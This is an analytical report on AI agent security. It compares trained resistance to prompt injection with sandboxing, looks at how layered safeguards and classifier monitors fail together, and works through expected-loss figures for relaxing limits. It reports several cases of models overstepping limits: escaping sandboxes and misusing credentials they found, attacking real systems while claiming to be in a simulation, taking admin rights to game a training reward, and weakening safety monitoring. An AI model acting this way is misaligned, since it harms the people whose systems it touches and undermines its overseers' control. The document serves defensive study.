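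The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached or tried to reach outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6–1.6%. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8%, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. All the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

The newer models' judgment was poor at keeping them from reaching through the hole in the sandbox, but much better at keeping them from misusing what they found outside. Since an agent has to reach outside before it can misuse anything, the figures imply that between about one in 50 and one in 13 of the newer models' attempts to reach outside ended in misuse. That makes their judgment a useful backstop when a sandbox has an undiscovered flaw, but it is less reassuring if the agent does damage merely by getting out. For instance, once the agent has read the other project's password, the password is in its working text,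 and a planted instruction could get the agent to send it to a stranger.

Every scenario had both a weakness and a temptation, which most working sandboxes probably don't offer at once, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents cause harm in real use. But a company may run the same faulty sandbox for thousands of sessions. If 10,000 sessions offered a similar weakness and temptation, a misuse rate of 0.6% would mean about 60 cases. Anthropic warns that better behaviour does not replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

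### Telling the agent where the boundary is

杨 reports that models in Siren reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when their standing instructions described it, stated what they could access, and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. The rate fell to about 2% or less for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. Each of these models had a reduction of at least 90%, so the smallest reductions must belong to older models.

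Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and tested auto mode. With the instructions, the tool and auto mode together, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

OpenAI's follow-up tests support the same conclusion. When agents attempted ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary, and they changed the surrounding software as well as the instructions, so the instructions may not explain the whole reduction.

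The wording of a limit matters too. In the July incidents, Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could look and falsely stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Such an instruction still applies when a sandbox fails, while a false description may lead the model to doubt that what it sees is real.

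But an instruction may become less effective during a long session. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if nothing came after the reminder. The figure fell to 55% after the model took one more step and 40% after three. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue what it was doing. The model had already been misbehaving in those sessions, so an instruction at the start of a fresh task might last longer. But the original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so even that instruction would have a long time to lose its effect.

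### Better training or better test recognition?

Newer models clearly do better in these tests, but a model could score well either because it has learned to respect boundaries or because it detects signs of a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organizations disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

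Some of Anthropic's experiments suggest that training matters. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic kept out of training. Adding training tasks about proper behaviour also lowered the rate, and Anthropic thinks this may explain part of the improvement.

Training can also make the problem worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on or that earlier models had cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Before that training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that training affects how far a model will go to finish a task. It doesn't show how much of the newer models' improvement on Siren came from training, and Anthropic says it has not fully established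 why they improved.

Agents can learn a lot about who is testing them. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the sandboxed agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was, and reconstructed part of its research history.

A model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being graded, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also take harmful actions because no real person can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a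 simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real situations.

A model's claim that it is in a simulation is a limited excuse, because Mythos 5 made the same claim on the real internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated versions of AISI's test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

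Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a low score on Siren could mean either that training worked or that the model recognised the bait. Anthropic's experiment on Mythos 5 suggests a way to tell which. It varied the evidence that the internet was real and measured whether the model acted differently. If a newer model respected the boundary even when the evidence strongly suggested that nobody was testing it, training would be the better explanation. If it began misusing what it found, the low score would be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

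### Resisting an attacker and respecting a boundary

An agent that never obeys a planted instruction may still break into a system to finish its work. To resist an injection, the agent has to ignore text that carries no authority and continue its user's task. But when it reaches a boundary, there may be no suspicious text to ignore. The pressure to go further comes from the legitimate task, and the right response may be to leave that task unfinished and ask for help.

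Training for one trait therefore needn't produce the other. Rewarding an agent for finishing its task despite injections teaches it to distrust instructions from strangers, but not necessarily to stop when it can't finish without exceeding its permissions. The persistence that helps it ignore distractions could even make it more likely to exceed a limit.

Such determination can develop during training. OpenAI trained its research model to be highly persistent and found that probing systems outside the task became more common during part of that training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received the reward. No attacker was involved, so a test that counted obeyed injections would have missed this behavior.

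Results for individual models also suggest that resistance to manipulation and respect for boundaries don't always go together. Mythos 5 resisted planted instructions slightly better than Opus 5 in Anthropic's July coding test, yet it misused what it found in about a quarter of Siren's scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol was much easier to hijack than the leading Claude models on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but it took unsanctioned actions in only one of its 35 runs at AISI, compared with nine of 43 for Mythos 5. The AISI runs were not independent, because later agents reused accounts an earlier one had left behind, so the comparison is rough. Sol also took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so its record at AISI doesn't establish that it respects boundaries in general.

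Agents can also misjudge a boundary while following their instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

To find out whether an agent will stay within its limits, a developer has to test that directly, using the kinds of obstacle the agent will meet at work and no attacker. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren is now part of the checks every new Claude model must pass before release.

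## Do trained resistance and containment fail independently?

Developers who use both trained resistance and containment expect one to hold when the other fails. The two together protect less if the same event can defeat both. A planted instruction that fools a model has no effect on a rule that blocks an address, but it has a fair chance of fooling a second model.

### From trenches to reactors

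Engineers call this approach defence in depth. In *Defense in Depth*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traces the term to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would meet another. The builders of the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, borrowed the idea. They added shielding walls, backup cooling and a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators.

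By 1957 the principle also covered protection of the public. A government report that year, quoted in NRC (2016), said that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed. The regulator's definition, in NRC's *Defense-in-depth*, calls for independent layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

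Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI safety in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, using the Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. If ten protections each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

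### What the multiplication assumes

Suppose an agent's training fails against 1% of attacks, and a second layer of defense also fails against 1%. Out of 10,000 attacks, 100 get past the training. If those 100 are no harder for the second layer to stop than any others, it misses 1% of them, so one attack in 10,000 gets past both.

Now suppose that 200 of the 10,000 attacks are unusually well disguised. Each layer misses half of these and catches everything else, so each still fails 1% of the time. But both layers miss about 50 of the disguised attacks, so the pair fails on about 1 attack in 200, fifty times as often as before. The layers fail together because the same attacks are hard for both, even though neither layer influences the other.

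Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two layers receive the same input and fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. For two layers that each fail 1% of the time, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
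| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 (always together) | 1 in 100 |

If trained resistance and containment each fail 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be if the two failed independently. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second layer stops about half of what gets past the first, so correlated layers can still be worth having.

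Testing can hardly settle whether a pair reaches the top row. A developer would need to run about 30,000 different attacks without a joint failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argued that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

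### What each safeguard added

The useful figure for a developer adding a safeguard is the share of successful attacks on the model that also get past the safeguard. If the model and the safeguard fail independently, this share equals the safeguard's ordinary miss rate. If the share is higher, their failures are correlated.

Anthropic tested its models in July 2026 with and without added safeguards. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of successful attempts, first without the safeguards and then with them. Each model faced 8,000 attempts in coding, 2,800 in computer use and 1,290 in the browser.

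| Model | Coding, injection probes | Computer use, injection probes | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 562 → 167 | 200 → 143 | 406 → 1 |
| Opus 5 | 45 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 48 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 25 → 7 | 63 → 41 | 12 → 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 36 → 33 | 23 → 13 | 383 → 0 |

In coding, the probes cut Opus 5's failure rate from 0.56% to 0.18%. They also cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 by about 70%, but Mythos 5's failure rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

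One possible reason is that a probe only adds a warning, and Mythos 5 may have given these warnings less weight. But in computer use the probes stopped nearly half of the otherwise successful attacks on Mythos 5, a larger share than for Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, so the model doesn't ignore warnings in general. Another possibility is that the few attacks that beat a resistant model are the best disguised, and so the hardest for a probe to detect. That fits Mythos 5 but not Sonnet 5. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded even less often in coding, yet the probes still helped a great deal.

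The Mythos 5 coding result also comes from too little data to support a strong conclusion. Even if every attempt were independent, 36 and 33 successes would be consistent with probes that have no effect or with probes that stop about 40% of attacks. The attempts weren't independent, because they came from only 40 scenarios. The number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11 when the probes were on, which is more likely due to chance than to harm from a warning. The contrast with Opus 5 is harder to attribute to chance, but a few unusual scenarios could account for it.

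The browser result is much stronger. Auto mode reduced the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. The least resistant models provide the best evidence about a safeguard because more attacks get far enough to test it. Attacks had succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios, so the 95% upper bound on auto mode's failure rate in such scenarios is about 4%. Auto mode also reduced the rate for Opus 5 to zero, but attacks had succeeded in only 11 scenarios, so the upper bound is 24%.

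The attacks and the surface changed along with the safeguard, so these columns don't show that auto mode is many times better than the probes. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because a warning leaves the decision to a model that the attacker is already deceiving, while the classifier can stop the action even if the deception works.

Anthropic's card says that the probes and the classifier "fail independently", because one inspects incoming text and the other inspects outgoing actions. This makes it harder to beat both, but it doesn't show that their failures are statistically independent. To show that, Anthropic would need to test both on the same attacks and measure how often each one misses and how often both do. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that testing layers separately can't predict how well the combination will hold, because an attacker who faces all the layers will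 look for different attacks.

### Why two models miss the same things

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs that different people wrote to do the same job would fail independently. Each program was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It argues that AI systems checking one another's work are more likely to share mistakes, because they have even more in common.

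Recent experiments support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. So as an agent and its classifier both improve, each may fail less often, but their remaining failures may overlap more.

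Adding more models helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If the average correlation between their errors is φ, nine judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8φ)

independent ones. In the main test φ was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do so on fewer than one. Across three sets of questions the models scored between 2.2 and 2.5, and human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a similar contrast for forecasting. The errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people.

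Unlike the work on sentence pairs and forecasts, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards for agents. Yang collected 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Some of the safeguards were language models that judged each action, and another was ordinary software that compared the action's text with 174 fixed patterns.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
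|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The patterns and the model failed together about as often as they would if their failures were independent, while the two models failed together almost five times as often as independence would imply. Choosing a model from another company didn't solve the problem, since a DeepSeek model shared errors with the other judges about as much as judges from a single company did with each other.

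Yang also added a fourth safeguard, either the patterns or another model, to each possible panel of three models. In total, the patterns caught 86 actions that the panels had missed, and a fourth model caught 22. A request for human review counts as a miss in these totals. If a person reliably handles such requests, the totals fall to 31 for the patterns and 21 for a fourth model.

Even if the patterns fail independently of the models, they can still fail often. They missed 53% of actions involving cloud services, which they didn't cover well. The lack of correlation may also depend on the test cases, most of which came from Yang's own project. On another team's collection of risky commands, the patterns' failures were partly correlated with the models'. Yang therefore says only that he detected no correlation in his main data, not that he established independence. The tests also didn't include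 an attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

A developer also can't assume that two mechanisms fail differently because they look different. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven varied safeguards against jailbreaks on an older open model. They compared each pair's failures with those from two runs of the same attack with no safeguard, and no pair's failures were clearly less alike. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests got through more easily than others, as the disguised attacks did in the worked example.

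### What hiding the text achieves

The agent and the classifier in auto mode are both Claude models, so they probably share some blind spots. Anthropic reduces this overlap by withholding tool results and the agent's own explanations from the classifier. A persuasive web page therefore can't manipulate the classifier directly. It has to lead the agent to an action that looks to the classifier like something harmless that the user wants. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex receives tool results, so it lacks this protection.

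Both Claude models still receive the user's message. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt that misled the agent would also have been evidence to a classifier that the user wanted the action. Training, probes and classifiers all rely on the user's wishes to some extent, so a deceived user can weaken all of them at once. Auto mode partly avoids this problem by refusing to approve sending secrets outside, whatever the user says.

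Delegation can create another shared input. When an agent gives work to a second agent, its instruction replaces the user's message, so the second agent's actions all look authorised. If the first agent has followed an injected instruction, the classifier watching the second would treat the attacker's goal as the user's. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when it is delegated and review the second agent's full history before its results go back to the first.

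### What a network rule shares with the model

In the login example, the stranger's wording in the bug report may determine whether the agent tries to send the password, but it doesn't affect whether the network rule blocks the connection. Against an outsider who can only plant text, the model and the rule share almost no cause of failure, so it is reasonable to multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

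An attacker who knows the network rule can still design one attack to get past both the rule and the model's trained resistance. The file that misled Claude Cowork contained instructions to upload documents to an address that the rule had to allow. Where auto mode's classifier can open an address for a command, the network rule is independent of the model's trained resistance only to the extent that the classifier is.

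Trained resistance and containment are more likely to fail together when the danger comes from the agent itself. A sandbox flaw usually does no harm until something looks for it. An agent that keeps to its task seldom looks for flaws, but one determined to finish an impossible task may search for hours, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

Suppose a sandbox fails in one in a million ordinary sessions, but in one in ten sessions where a capable agent tries to get out. If the agent tries in one session in a thousand, the chance of an escape in any given session is one in 10,000. Treating the two failures as independent would mean multiplying one in a thousand by one in a million, which gives one in a billion and is 100,000 times too low. A correct estimate uses the sandbox's failure rate against an agent whose restraint has already failed, and that rate is likely to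 rise as agents become more capable.

### Greater reliability, greater access

Trained resistance and containment can also become linked through the people who set them. Anthropic reports that over the year to May 2026, the chance of failure fell while the damage a failure could cause grew, until access that could take down an internal service had become routine.

Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and each failure costs $1,000, for an average loss of $1 per task. Better training reduces failures to one in 10,000 tasks, and the developer responds by giving the agent access to systems where a failure costs $100,000. The average loss rises to $10 per task.

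Researchers call this response risk compensation and have long disagreed about how strong it is. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment in cars by taking more risks, which cancelled out the lives the equipment saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant sign that belts made people drive more dangerously. Compensation is therefore possible, but it may not always cancel out the benefit of a safety measure.

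Unlike a careless driver, Anthropic took on the added risk deliberately when it widened agents' access. It argues that people forgo more by not using agents as they become able to do the work of a person or a team, and that this justifies wider access if developers can cap the damage. Greater capability didn't automatically bring wider access, though. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great. Its account doesn't establish how much reliability contributed to the decision to widen access, since agents' growing usefulness would have created pressure to do so anyway.

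Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They have partly replaced approving actions beforehand with interrupting the agent, which may or may not be as safe.

Risk compensation can make trained resistance and containment fail together. A developer may loosen containment because a model did well on a test of its resistance to manipulation. If the test was too easy, the model is more vulnerable to manipulation than the developer thinks, and its containment is weaker too.

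### Can another layer make things worse?

Each layer adds software that someone has to maintain and an attacker can study. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service that was itself part of a restricted network, and Claude Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent from a company's security software.

Combining layers can also cause unexpected refusals. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their seven safeguards, the system wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from measuring the safeguards separately. Users who encounter that many refusals will look for a way to turn the safeguards off.

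When Yang added patterns for cloud services to his fixed set, the set's miss rate fell by a fifth. But the new patterns added nothing to the panels of three models, which were already catching the same actions. A company that used both and looked only at the set's miss rate would have wrongly believed it was safer.

These are good reasons to be selective about layers, but they don't justify relying on one. Adding a layer that can only refuse actions doesn't weaken the others unless its software opens a new way in or someone loosens another limit because of it. Developers can check for both. They can also match the number of layers to the danger, as advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended after a meeting in 2000, according to the commission's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities*. An agent that edits files in a temporary container needs less protection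 than one that can change a company's live database. Taking away a password the database agent doesn't need adds very little complexity and protects against mistakes that a second model might well repeat.

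## When is trained resistance strong enough to relax a limit?

Before relaxing a limit, a company needs to know the attack success rate, how many attacks its agents will face, how much damage each successful attack would do, and how much harm the limit was preventing.

### Expected loss

For attacks hidden in what an agent reads, the average loss over a period is

items read × share that are hostile × attack success rate × damage per success

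Suppose a company's agents read a million web pages, files and emails a month. One in 10,000 contains an injection, and 0.2% of the injections work. These figures are assumed, though single attempts succeeded against Opus 5 at the same 0.2% rate on Gray Swan's benchmark in July. The agents would encounter 100 injections a month and obey about 2.4 a year.

If each successful attack costs the company $500, perhaps because an engineer has to rebuild a test environment, the company loses an average of $1,200 a year. With the same model, the average loss is $12 million a year if each successful attack exposes customer records and costs $5 million.

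The hostile share is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Anthropic told NIST in March 2026 that the threats it described came from its own research and red-teaming, not from observed incidents.

The formula also leaves out harm that happens without an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes every email that fits either one. If agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month and one in 10,000 ends in a harmful mistake or overeager action, that adds 12 harmful events a year, five times as many as the injections cause. Injection tests don't measure how often these events happen.

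Relaxing a limit makes sense if the added loss is smaller than the benefit and the company could survive the worst single failure. The added loss depends on what replaces the limit. Going by Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, replacing approval prompts with auto mode would cut the loss from dangerous commands by about 87%. But if auto mode's classifier replaced a network rule that had blocked every dangerous connection, the loss from those connections would rise from zero.

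### Fewer successes or smaller ones

The company losing $12 million a year could cut its expected loss to $120,000 either with better training that makes successful manipulation 100 times rarer or with a cap that limits the damage from each success to $50,000.

| | Successes | Cost of each | Average yearly loss | Chance of a $5 million loss within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training | One in about 42 years | $5 million | $120,000 | 21% |
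| Capped damage | 2.4 a year | $50,000 | $120,000 | None, if the cap holds for each success and someone responds to repeated losses |

A company with $2 million in reserve could absorb the capped losses even in a bad year with ten successful attacks, but not a single $5 million loss.

If the company expects to lose $50,000 two or three times a year, it can also check that estimate within a year, provided it notices the losses. A company that expects one successful attack in 42 years learns little from a decade without one, and its estimate may be badly wrong. Gray Swan's stronger attacker, for example, raised the success rate against Opus 5 in coding from under 3% to over 90%.

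However, a cap on what an attacker can gain from each success doesn't limit the total. Someone who can trick a refund agent out of $50 can try again a thousand times, so the software also needs a daily limit.

### Attackers respond to the stakes

The formula treats its four numbers as independent, but a larger prize can increase both the number of attacks and their success rate. If an attacker gains what the victim loses and 0.2% of attempts work, each attempt is worth an average of $1 when the prize is $500 and $10,000 when it is $5 million. An attacker who expects $10,000 from each attempt can afford to plant many more injections and to practise on the same model first. If the hostile share rises tenfold and the success rate rises from 0.2% to 1%, successful attacks on the company rise from 2.4 a year to 120.

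Anthropic wrote in March that most attackers could still make more money from phishing or ransomware than from targeting agents, but predicted that attacks would become more frequent and sophisticated as agents gained access to more valuable things. An agent's good record with limited access is therefore weak evidence of how well it will resist attacks with wider access.

### Three deployments compared

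Dropping approval prompts, widening permissions and removing the sandbox affect the expected loss differently. The table applies the rule to three common set-ups.

| Deployment | Approval prompts | Permissions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in a disposable container | Drop them | Widen them inside the container | Keep it |
| Coding agent on a laptop with cloud credentials | Replace routine ones with auto mode, but keep them for production changes | Narrow them | Keep it, or add one |
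| Browser agent with email and payments | Drop them for reading and drafting, but keep them for payments and new recipients | Widen them only under a cap | Keep it, though it won't protect the accounts |

Suppose the company deletes the container after each task. The container holds a copy of the code and no passwords, and it can connect only to a service for installing software. A successful attack costs $500, so at 2.4 successful attacks a year the company loses $1,200. If people answering approval prompts stop 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the prompts save about $163 a year. Answering them would cost about $4,200 a year, even if it took only one engineer ten minutes a day at $100 an hour.

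Dropping the prompts is therefore reasonable even if the model's resistance is mediocre. But the same calculation can't justify removing the container, because each successful attack costs only $500 with the container in place. A hijacked agent could also plant a flaw in the code it writes, and that code leaves the container, so the $500 figure holds only if someone checks the code before it goes live. If the code itself is valuable, the company also has to make sure the agent can't publish it through the installation service.

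In the **laptop** case, a developer's coding agent can use credentials that control the company's cloud systems, and a successful attack could cost $5 million. If the agent reads 10,000 pages a month, the assumed rates imply one successful attack in about 42 years. But a company with 100 such laptops would again expect 2.4 a year.

The 0.2% rate also doesn't apply to a prompt that the user pastes in. Such a prompt nearly always worked in Anthropic's phishing exercise, so if one employee a year fell for a similar email, that alone could add almost one successful attack a year. Auto mode's ban on sending secrets outside should stop some of these attacks.

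This agent could also do serious damage without an attacker. Anthropic describes two sessions in which auto mode stopped Claude from overstepping a request. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

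These results support replacing routine approval prompts with auto mode, but not handing over the most dangerous decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The better remedy is to take the credentials off the laptop and issue a narrow, temporary one when a task needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, recommends such credentials for privileged actions. If this change reduces the possible damage from $5 million to $500, it lowers the expected loss as much as making the model 10,000 times harder to hijack.

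The **browser agent** reads untrusted pages, has access to private email and can spend money. Suppose it reads 5,000 pages and emails a month, and one in 1,000 contains an injection because anyone can send it email. It would then meet 60 injections a year. The table below uses the attack success rates measured without safeguards in Anthropic's July browser test.

| Model | Yearly loss with a $100 cap per success | Yearly loss with $20,000 at risk per success |
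|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (3.70%) | $222 | $44,400 |
| Mythos 5 (29.7%) | $1,782 | $356,400 |

Choosing the more resistant model cuts the loss by a factor of 8, while the cap cuts it by a factor of 200. With auto mode on, neither model obeyed an injection in that test's 129 scenarios, but this result doesn't rule out that a model would obey one in about 2% of similar scenarios.

Email is harder to cap than money, because whoever controls a mailbox can often reset the passwords to other accounts. A sandbox helps little because it protects the computer, and this damage happens through accounts the agent is already logged in to. The company should instead limit what the accounts can do and have a person confirm payments and messages to new recipients.

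Anthropic gradually widened access to its browser agent, Claude in Chrome. According to its letter to NIST, it first released the agent to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned to build safeguards before offering the agent to all paying users. In March 2026, Anthropic still called the product a research preview.

### Five conditions for relaxing a limit

A company should relax a limit because of trained resistance only if it can cap or reverse the damage, monitor the agent, and restore the limit. It should also have tests that match the agent's job and repeat them for each new model.

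#### Capped or reversible damage

The more damage a successful injection could do, the more testing the company needs before it relaxes a limit. Suppose it accepts an average loss of $10,000 a year and its agents meet 1,200 injections a year. If each successful injection costs $500, the success rate can be as high as 1.7%, and about 180 different test scenarios without a failure would support that. If each costs $5 million, the rate has to stay below one in 600,000, which would take 1.8 million scenarios without a failure. In practice, testing alone can justify relaxing a limit only in the first case.

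It can be hard to judge in advance whether damage is reversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agent could not undo the removal, and the customer who lost the place was not its user. A company therefore has to count harm to outsiders as well.

Some useful work, such as repairing a live database, can't fully meet this condition. A backup or a trial run on a copy can reduce the possible damage, and a person can approve the final step.

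#### Tests that match the job

The tests should use the same kind of environment as the agent's work, because Mythos 5 resisted manipulation well in coding but poorly in a browser. The attackers should be able to adapt their attacks. At least one set of results should come from the model with its safeguards off, so that the company knows what protection remains if they fail.

Few companies can run such tests, and many can't switch off a provider's safeguards. The methods are also immature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". A small company will usually have to rely on the developer's published results. Because that evidence is weaker, the company should set tighter limits on the damage an agent could do.

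#### Retesting

A new model can be easier to hijack than the old one, as Mythos 5 was. Changes to the agent's tools also matter, and Anthropic points out that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behavior after a customer has approved it. The six agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose permissions the company checked only at the start. Other agents came to trust it, and an attacker who compromised one of its minor tools could then alter contracts and approve payments.

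Retesting is a burden when new models arrive so often. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks. But a company doesn't have to finish testing a new model on the day it's released. It can keep using the old version for a while, or run the new one under the stricter limits until testing is done.

#### Monitoring

If nobody notices successful attacks, the measured success rate will be zero no matter how many there are. Ordinary logs may not reveal them. Anthropic observes that after an injection leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them.

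Monitors need checking as well. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. The six agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems and preventing agents from writing to their own logs.

Monitoring often detects harm only after it has happened, so it can't replace a cap on damage. It can still stop an attack that has succeeded once from succeeding fifty times.

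#### A way to restore the limit

People build their work around an agent's access, so taking it away gets harder over time. Before relaxing a limit, a company should decide what would make it restore the limit and who can do so without a long discussion. The six agencies suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

Anthropic had to do something similar in 2026 after the incidents in its hacking tests, pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new monitoring classifier. Anthropic reports that most of this training has resumed but some environments will stay paused until someone reviews them by hand. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

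The pause delayed work, which is a real drawback. But if a company can't accept the delay of restoring a limit, relaxing that limit is in effect a permanent decision and needs much stronger evidence.

### Are the conditions too strict?

Anthropic argues that if a person has to approve every action, much of the benefit of using an agent disappears and the person might as well do the task. Another filing to NIST, *Agent Security RFI*, warns that excessive caution could stall adoption, or that adoption could continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a correction. Excessive caution can also be unsafe, because frustrated users turn protections off.

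For much everyday work, the conditions are easy to meet. The disposable container meets the most important one by design, and the company can drop the prompts without elaborate tests of the model. For the laptop and the browser agent, most of the work is moving a credential or setting a payment limit, which interrupts people less than constant prompts do.

The objection is strongest for an agent that keeps a live service running overnight. The agent needs powerful access, nobody is awake to approve its actions, and no software can fully limit the damage from an outage. The conditions, read strictly, would rule this agent out. Yet the alternative may be a tired engineer who makes as many mistakes, and it would be odd to forbid an agent that does the job more safely.

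A company could reasonably go ahead in that case if it compares the two fairly, counting attacks as well as mistakes, and including the chance that one attack works on every copy of the agent at once. The company would then be accepting a known risk because the alternative is worse. It wouldn't have shown that trained resistance makes the limit unnecessary, and it should still keep any limit that doesn't interfere with the work.

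### How Anthropic justifies trusting its own models

Anthropic faces this decision on a larger scale because its models have extensive access to the company's systems. Its August 2026 Risk Report examines whether a misaligned model could use that access to cause a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in the report because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

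*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument claim by claim. Anthropic considers severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in its newer models partly because it had not observed any in earlier models, which were trained in similar ways. This reasoning depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight. If they could, the lack of observed misalignment would be much weaker evidence.

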